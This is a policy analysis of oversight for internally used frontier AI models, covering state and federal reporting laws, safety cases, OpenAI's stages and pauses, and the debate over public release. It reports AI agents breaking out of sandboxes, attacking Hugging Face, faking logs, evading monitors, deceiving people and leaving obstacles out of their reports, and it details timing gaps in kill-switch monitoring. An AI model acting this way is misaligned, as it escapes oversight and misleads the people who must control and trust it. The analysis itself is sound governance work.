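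Even if the incident was reportable, the deadlines would have made little difference to what the state knew. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and told the public the next day, before the deadlines of July 23 in New York and August 4 in California. A duty to report an earlier event might have been more useful. By July 7, OpenAI had discovered that agents had taken administrator control of one of its servers. If that had been reportable within 72 hours, the report would have been due on July 10, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on July 22. A state office probably could not have done much in a day, but having to consider whether to report might have led OpenAI to look harder at what its agents were doing.

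A report would also have contained little. The state's form must ask for the date of the incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use, but the laws do not specify whether a test counts as internal use. The report would have stayed confidential, and the public would have had to wait for an annual summary that combines all incidents and removes the names. California's first summary is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later.

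Members of the public can also report incidents under both laws, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

### Proposals to widen the duty to report

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, after lobbying against the bill the year before. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

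The wording fits the Hugging Face attack closely but fits some of OpenAI's other incidents less well. When the company's long-running model broke out of its sandbox to enter a contest on GitHub, it bypassed OpenAI's own security but took no one's secrets. The request for better internal security would apply to that case, but the proposed monitoring for serious incidents might not. A company could also monitor its models carefully without reporting anything to the state.

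Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what the government needs to learn. Companies would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. Deception and loss of control would be sufficient to require a report, but no longer necessary. A regulator could refine the list over time and would have the power to investigate. Their approach would remove the main flaw in the present definition, which is that a company may need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it knows whether the law requires a report.

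### The proposed federal act and its meaning of "deploy"

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill, would give the federal government much stronger powers than either state has. It was introduced in Congress on September 29, 2025, the day SB 53 became law in California. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The programme would examine risks such as scheming and loss of control, many of which can arise before release.

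The bill's definition of "deploy" makes these powers hard to apply to a model used only inside a company. Kwon and Casper explain that a developer deploys a system by releasing it or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". The duty to take part applies to anyone developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which arguably includes a company that builds a model only to speed up its own research. But the ban that backs up this duty only prohibits deploying without having complied, so the government cannot use it against a company that never lets the model out of its custody.

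The government would also struggle to find such a company. It could demand the weights of a model it knew about, but when only staff use a model, there is no product launch and there are no user complaints to alert anyone. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the law for years without being caught unless an employee spoke out or the company released the model.

If Heron's developer refuses to take part in the programme but plans to sell Heron, the ban gives it a strong reason to change its mind. If it wants Heron only to help build a successor, it can carry on, and the ban matters only once the successor is ready for sale.

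Congress has not enacted the bill, and Mission Local noted in September 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. If the bill does not pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again. That would be a good opportunity to extend its enforcement provisions to internal use.

### Federal access before release

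The federal government has gained influence over releases without a new law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order includes a statement that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On June 12, three days after Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was able to restore them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

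In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The description is persuasive about the effect on companies, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request. The order's denial is still formally correct, since no statute requires a developer to apply for permission.

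A real licensing system would also have advantages that this arrangement lacks, because licence applicants normally know the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which version of a model the government tests, whether its filters are on, or what result would lead officials to object. Customers can thus learn very little from the fact that a model went through federal testing.

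Both the access and the restrictions are tied to release. Thirty days is longer than most outside evaluations with published lengths, so federal testers may be able to examine a model more thoroughly than private testers do. But the company's staff may have used the model for months before federal testing starts. Withdrawing a product stops customers from using it, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Likewise, limiting who could buy GPT-5.6 did nothing to contain the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests that July. A research model that a company never plans to release, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, has no release date from which to count back 30 days.

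### Three gaps, and what changed during 2026

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight: unclear scope, fixed checks on systems that keep changing, and a lack of information. Most of the year's incidents happened later, so they can be used to test this analysis.

They worried that regulators would not know where research ends and regulated use begins. Both state laws still leave "extensively" undefined. The Hugging Face incident exposed a related problem that they discussed less. The agents were taking a test when they caused harm, not doing the company's work, and the laws leave it unclear whether a test counts as internal use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which is extensive by most measures, but even a broad definition of "extensive" use would not have helped unless it included large evaluations.

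Checks at fixed intervals became a more serious problem as development accelerated, because a summary every three months could easily miss an entire model. The three Anthropic models that METR investigated finished training between July and October, and the company could have started using one and replaced it with another between two summaries. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. If summaries followed calendar quarters, the next one would have been due at the end of September, more than two months after OpenAI had publicly disclosed everything the summary was likely to contain.

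California and New York try to address changes between summaries by requiring companies to explain when a modified model needs a new public report. Kwon and Casper object that each company writes its own criteria, so it can treat each of many small changes as too minor to count. The duty also applies only to deployment, so a company does not have to publish a transparency report when it retrains a model for its staff, however drastic the changes.

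Lawmakers have done the most to address the lack of information. When Kwon and Casper wrote, neither state had any independent way to verify a company's summaries. Illinois has since passed the first American law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). On September 9, California's governor signed two laws on auditing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that one establishes a framework for audits of AI systems and models, and the other creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for their independence.

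These laws should make it easier to find a competent auditor. How much audits reveal about internal use will depend on whether auditors can examine unreleased models and how staff use them, or only the products and documents a company chooses to show. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, describes an arrangement in which government trusts companies to design their own safety practices but verifies their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, the state has relied much more on trust than on verification. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee and wrote one of the auditing laws, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying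 with SB 53.

New York's registration rule will help a little from January by giving the state a record of which large developers work there, who owns them and whom to call. The state will not learn which models they have, because the registration statement identifies only the company. The law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

Employees may be a better source of information. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report a serious danger if their job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous reporting channel. These provisions do not cover an engineer who merely notices something odd while using an internal model, though other state laws may. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

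### Better reports on internal use, and the objections

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, proposes a common format for reports on internal use. A single report is designed to meet the requirements of California law, New York law and the EU's code of practice. A developer would write one whenever its staff got access to a substantially more capable or riskier model, and would have to argue that the internal use was safe.

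The format treats harm as the result of three risk factors combined with at least one of two threats, one of which is an insider. For each combination, the developer reports specific indicators. To save work, the report can usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. The developer would share information about insiders mainly with regulators, in confidence, because publishing it could show a dishonest employee where the controls are weak.

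Tying the report to a new model would solve part of the timing problem. Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Under their proposal, the company would have written its report at the start of those weeks, not at the end of a quarter. They also count pre-release testing as part of internal use, which would remove the doubt about evaluations. But the company would still judge whether a model was "substantially" riskier than the last one. OpenAI's persistent research model was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company that looked mainly at size or benchmark scores might have seen no need for a new report.

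One objection to stricter rules is their cost. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposals would mean more spending on staff, technology and internal reviews, which could protect established companies from smaller competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI itself warned California in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs. OpenAI has since said that its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

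Monitoring every training run is expensive, but small companies would be exempt if the rule kept SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. That could change, because the law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update its definitions. A written report costs far less than monitoring. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden further by letting companies report most events at regular intervals and send only a brief immediate notice while they are still containing an incident.

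Different state rules add to the cost. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's briefing, contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day deadline and notes the tension between state rules and the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. Both states would let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, if one existed.

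Confidentiality involves a more difficult tradeoff. Details of how a model escaped or which controls failed could help attackers and competitors. California's legislature kept incident reports and internal-use assessments out of public records because publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Companies may also write more honestly if they expect their reports to stay confidential. But a confidential report helps only if someone who reads it can act on it, and a state emergency office has limited expertise in frontier models.

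Arnold and Llerena recommend sharing information from assessments of internal use with federal agencies and other capable bodies, because these assessments may be the most likely source of information that matters to national security. California's law expressly allows the state to share incident reports and reports from employees, but does not mention the summaries on internal use. New York may share both incident reports and the summaries. New York's rule seems better because it protects the information from publication without confining it to one office.

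### A lawsuit against development itself

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

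If the plaintiffs won, the order would apply to the trained model before anyone had tested or sold it. No statute described here goes that far. SB 53 assumes that companies will build these models and requires them to describe how they manage the risks. Its duties are in addition to those under other laws, so a company cannot defend itself simply by showing that it has published its framework and filed its summaries. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that training a model can be an unfair business practice even if the company never sells it.

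## How companies decide that a model may move to the next stage

American law lets a developer train a model, test it and give it to staff without asking permission, and European law leaves most judgements about risk to the developer. Companies therefore usually decide, under their own policies, when a model is ready for its next use. OpenAI's current scheme, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

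### OpenAI's three stages

In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models inside sandboxes. Internal deployment begins when employees use a model for practical work, and external deployment begins when people outside the company can use it. It is sensible for the research stage to cover evaluation as well as training, because models broke into outside systems during tests over the summer.

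| | Research | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, testing and sandboxed experiments | Practical work by OpenAI's staff | Work by customers and the public |
| What the model can reach | No live internet during frontier training | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, if staff connect it | Whatever the product and the user allow |
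| What OpenAI relies on most | Sandboxing and monitoring | Alignment, controls built into the system, live monitoring | Alignment and system controls, with restricted access to some abilities |

During training, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it concentrates on limiting what the model can reach. Sandboxes restrict the model's permissions, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these controls by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The attempts at contact look like a response to the message board that agents built before the Hugging Face attack.

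OpenAI loosens these limits for internal deployment, because a coding agent that cannot read the company's code is of little use. It then depends much more on the model to stay within its task. According to IT之家, monitoring at this stage concentrates on attempts to get around security limits, take data out of the company or send sensitive information somewhere unauthorised.

The review before internal deployment is the hardest to do well. A company can test a sandbox by attacking it, but much of the evidence for a model's alignment comes from tests that newer models increasingly recognise as tests. The company must rely on that evidence when it connects the model to its own code and servers.

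The scheme is also vague about who conducts the reviews. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the company does not commit to involving either body every time.

### What a safety case must show

OpenAI has begun to base some of these decisions on safety cases, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used for much longer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, so a company would also have to explain why training or fine-tuning a model is safe enough.

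Suppose Heron's developer wants to give checkpoint 5 to its engineers as a coding agent. It might argue that the agent cannot reach anything outside the company, and that a monitor would catch it if it misused an engineer's password. To support the first claim, the developer could present the results of attempts to break out of the network. To support the second, it could plant 100 examples of password misuse and report that the monitor caught 92.

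A critic can now ask about the eight planted examples it missed, or whether a real agent would be as easy to catch. If the engineers later connect the agent to the internet, the first claim becomes false and the developer has to revise the case, even though the weights are the same. A test score alone would not be a safety case, because the developer must also explain why the score makes this particular use safe.

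OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five claims that could help show a misaligned model will not cause severe harm:

- The model is not capable of doing it without human help.
- It applies human values even in unfamiliar situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop it.
- Its surroundings and permissions leave it no way to act.

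For years, companies could rely mainly on the first claim, but OpenAI can no longer make it about cyberattacks by its strongest models. The second and fourth are also becoming harder to support. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A safety case for such a model has to depend heavily on the protection its surroundings provide, and OpenAI relaxes that protection when staff start using the model.

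OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI recommends that developers:

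- avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its training tasks, partly by cleaning up the tasks and penalising exploits;
- keep the model's written reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward it, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning;
- measure how often the model recognises tests, and set a level at which work must stop;
- use checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch;
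- store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them;
- set up live monitoring that can alert a person and pause a run automatically.

The advice on records is especially relevant because some agents in the Hugging Face incident faked parts of their activity logs. Several of the other measures would produce evidence for a safety case but not the argument itself. Someone still has to decide how much test recognition is acceptable and explain why a run below that level is safe.

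In September OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Six weeks later, on November 9, it announced that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI is unlikely to have reached aviation's standards in six weeks, so the documents it now approves are probably less demanding than the name suggests. Requiring a written argument for every job is still an improvement on starting work without one.

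### High and Critical capability

Unlike the November scheme, the 2025 framework bases its duties mainly on what a model can do. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat.

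Under its framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level. For a model that reaches the Critical level, it also needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It must halt further development of such a model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

The framework's specific guidelines for High models vary by subject:

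| Subject | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before external deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Strong security | Nothing further listed | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Strong security | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | Strong security | Nothing further listed | Nothing further listed |

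The last row is surprising, since a model that is good at AI research will probably have its largest effects inside an AI company. Strong security would make the model's weights harder to steal but would do little to stop it from sabotaging its successor. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement, and the company went further than the guidelines in that row by increasing monitoring and checking the model's alignment.

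Before a covered deployment, OpenAI's staff prepare a Capabilities Report. They try to find the most the model can do, using the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. If the model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report then assesses the planned deployment with its protections in place. Keeping the reports separate should prevent the company from concluding that a model is harmless when a filter is blocking its harmful outputs. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

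A policy based on capability can miss a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but behaves worse. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was similar in size to one already on sale. The framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability. The safeguards against a misaligned model rated High in cybersecurity apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether a test counts. The November scheme is better on this point because it requires containment for research and testing even if the model has not crossed a new capability threshold.

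### Other companies' policies

Other developers had similar ideas before 2026. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three companies it covered had set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The companies typically planned to evaluate models during training, before deployment and afterwards. OpenAI also borrowed from competitors for its 2025 framework. The framework's two reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy, and some of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track come from Meta.

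*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 policies, shows that companies differed in what triggered a decision and who made it. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached an "alert threshold" triggered a response plan, which internal councils had to review and approve. Anthropic promised an "affirmative case", similar to a safety case, that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. It also referred high-risk decisions to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors.

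A company's written policy does not always predict what it will do. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, although its policy did not require this. The decision was cautious, but if a company can go well beyond its policy, outsiders can rely less on the policy to predict what the company will do with its next model.

### The Astra decisions and the two pauses

OpenAI's rules had their first serious test in August, when its Astra model approached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

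| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused internal work on Astra |
| August 18 | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra to the public |
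| September 20 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| October 1 | Resumed training without live internet access |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra, having shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached its August 7 conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Acting before it had proof was cautious. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that internal work on Astra was to remain paused until it met stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for the wider changes. By August 18, some Astra training and evaluations met the new standard, but a significant number of other jobs were still waiting.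 OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. But it was still rewriting the document when it announced the training pause, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was therefore deciding what protections a Critical model needed when it might already have had one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggested that the bigger test would be whether the next version made the emergency safeguards permanent.

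OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the public release of such a model, 27 days after the first warning. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, so a Critical rating does not in itself rule out selling a model. Customers got a product with strong restrictions, and only some could use its most powerful cyber tools.

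Those restrictions also affected ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when it was unrelated to security. A user of ChatGPT or Codex might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task run through the API would stop.

### The September pause

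On September 20, a research model in training got around the sandbox's internet restrictions through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used DNS requests to contact an external chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The monitoring system quickly alerted a person, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, so staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone stopped the run manually about two and a half hours later.

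The pause that followed lasted 11 days and covered some training, evaluation and other work in which the most capable models used tools. OpenAI then built Control Room, a central system that can stop any research job. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before generating more output. After someone orders a stop, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, it blocks every job that depends on it.

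This fixes the part of the process that failed in September. It is also sensible to put the control in the software that runs the model, because individual research programs change often and a faulty one might not stop when ordered to. But the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, the monitoring system has up to 30 minutes to raise an alert, and staff have up to another 30 to decide whether the alert is false before they must pause the work. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour without anyone missing a target. The monitoring system can also order a stop itself, which should speed up the response in clear cases.

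Outside reviewers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during 2026, and the company then widened its coverage.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of holding back a model to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

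OpenAI gave up a planned product because of how the model behaved, although it had already released a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. This is the best evidence that the company's reviews can stop a release. But it must decide separately whether staff can use a model it keeps from customers, and the same faults might be more serious in an agent with access to internal systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found that the new model had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted its refusals in response. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models recognise them more often. This concern is reasonable, and although it does not show that the new model behaves worse in real use,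 it does mean that OpenAI needed better evidence than last time to justify the same confidence.

### Companies as judges of their own evidence

The company that builds a model also designs many of the tests, writes the safety case and decides whether the case is good enough. It loses money if it rejects the case. The Indian Express editorial *Let AI safety catch up* notes that people have long warned against letting companies in a race set their own limits. Even careful staff may find it hard to be strict about a model their colleagues have spent months building.

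The 2025 framework gives OpenAI considerable discretion. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the company may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions help, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

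One reply is that the company knows its models best and has acted against its own commercial interest. It paused training twice and shelved a product, at real commercial cost, which suggests that the reviews are not only for show. But outsiders cannot tell how often a reviewer accepted weak evidence and let a model through, so they cannot judge how strict the process usually is.

Another response is to bring in outside assessors, as OpenAI did in November with four. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research will also examine whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests. A safety case would depend on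 claims about these matters.

The terms partly protect the assessors' independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. But if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee with something damaging to report may therefore decide not to contact them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-level" access in September, and Mowshowitz considers the programme well short of that.

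OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but if "deployment" means release to the public, the government's tests could still come after months of internal use. The Indian Express suggests making outside access compulsory, which would give assessors more bargaining power than they have when the company can set the terms of access.

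Courts may provide another check. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to produce records, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

### The case for keeping the strongest models internal

On November 24, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their most capable internal models could be released safely. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) notes that Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some staff believed the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

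The main argument for withholding a model is that the public includes people who will try to misuse it. A determined user can keep rewording a request until the model answers it, and a monitor may not notice in time. If the result is a biological weapon, withdrawing the product will not undo the harm. Fewer people have access inside the company, and their employer knows who they are.

Withholding a model also gives foreign competitors less to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. They follow by training on the answers of American models (distillation) and by reusing methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies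 would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The article therefore predicts that release delays would preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it.

This argument concerns the gap between countries. Delaying a release does not make the models safer, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that it does not slow the growth of capabilities. The estimates are also uncertain, because competitors can learn from research papers, former employees and stolen files even if a model never goes on sale.

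### The case against, and what the two sides disagree about

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Someone can steal an internal model's weights, and the model may escape, help a malicious employee or sabotage its successor.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to help develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes also requiring that the public has been able to use the model for at least 90 days first. In Patel's example, Anthropic could not use Mythos for internal AI research unless Fable was also on sale.

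The argument for releasing a model to the public before using it for AI research is that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model. If a company's monitors cannot catch a user who wants a bioweapon, they are unlikely to catch a group of agents quietly corrupting the next model's training data. A company that does not trust a model with the public should therefore trust it even less with AI research. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises this as taking the lower-stakes risk first.

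Patel claims that the problems of public release are a subset of those a company must solve before using a model to build its successor. The argument is strong when the problem is the model's own behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly deceived people and exceeded its instructions, and those faults could do at least as much damage in a laboratory as in a customer's office. The argument is weaker when the problem is misuse. A model that obeys whoever is using it would be dangerous if a terrorist had access to it, but trusted researchers might use the same model safely. Preventing jailbreaks by strangers is therefore largely an exception to Patel's claim.

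Patel's proposal also depends on how closely the public product resembles the internal tool. Patel accepts that companies should have time to add filters, and that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research to keep foreign competitors from using them for it. If they did, 90 days of public use would provide little direct evidence about how the model behaves when it does that research. The public might still make the valuable discovery that the model lies about its work or ignores instructions, but probably wouldn't discover that it sabotages training code if the product refuses to write any.

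Patel expects companies to release less as their internal models improve. Preparing a product takes filters, interfaces, legal work and extra training, which divert effort from building the next model. A release may also provoke opposition from governments and from workers who fear for their jobs. A company may come to value an early lead in superintelligence more than sales of its current models. Because progress is accelerating, a delay of the same number of months would leave publicly available models further behind internal ones.

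Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a simpler rule under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research. Using a chart from METR's investigation of Anthropic, Brinton estimates that between late February and late September 2026 the company's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on AECI, an index of general capability. The estimate rises to 5.4 points when it accounts for the weeks when a government intervention forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The intervention therefore widened the gap between what Anthropic's staff could use and what the public knew from experience.

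That gap matters because people outside the company can respond only to abilities they know about. A public release lets software makers look for flaws, researchers study failures and legislators see which abilities they may have to deal with. It also gives attackers the same model, or at least the filtered version. People who favour withholding the model want defenders to get it first, as in Anthropic's partner programme. This works best if the defenders are few and easy to identify. It is harder to choose partners who can prepare everyone else for job losses, fraud or an AI company that has become too powerful.

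The two sides could agree more easily if they treated release and internal use as separate decisions. Patel's main objection is to a company that withholds a model from the public while using it to build the next one. A company that withholds a model could also stop using it for research, which would remove much of that risk, though someone could still steal the weights. The staff who want training to stop are asking for something close to this. Companies that want to keep training need another way to judge whether the model can safely help build its successor, because neither releasing nor withholding it will show this.
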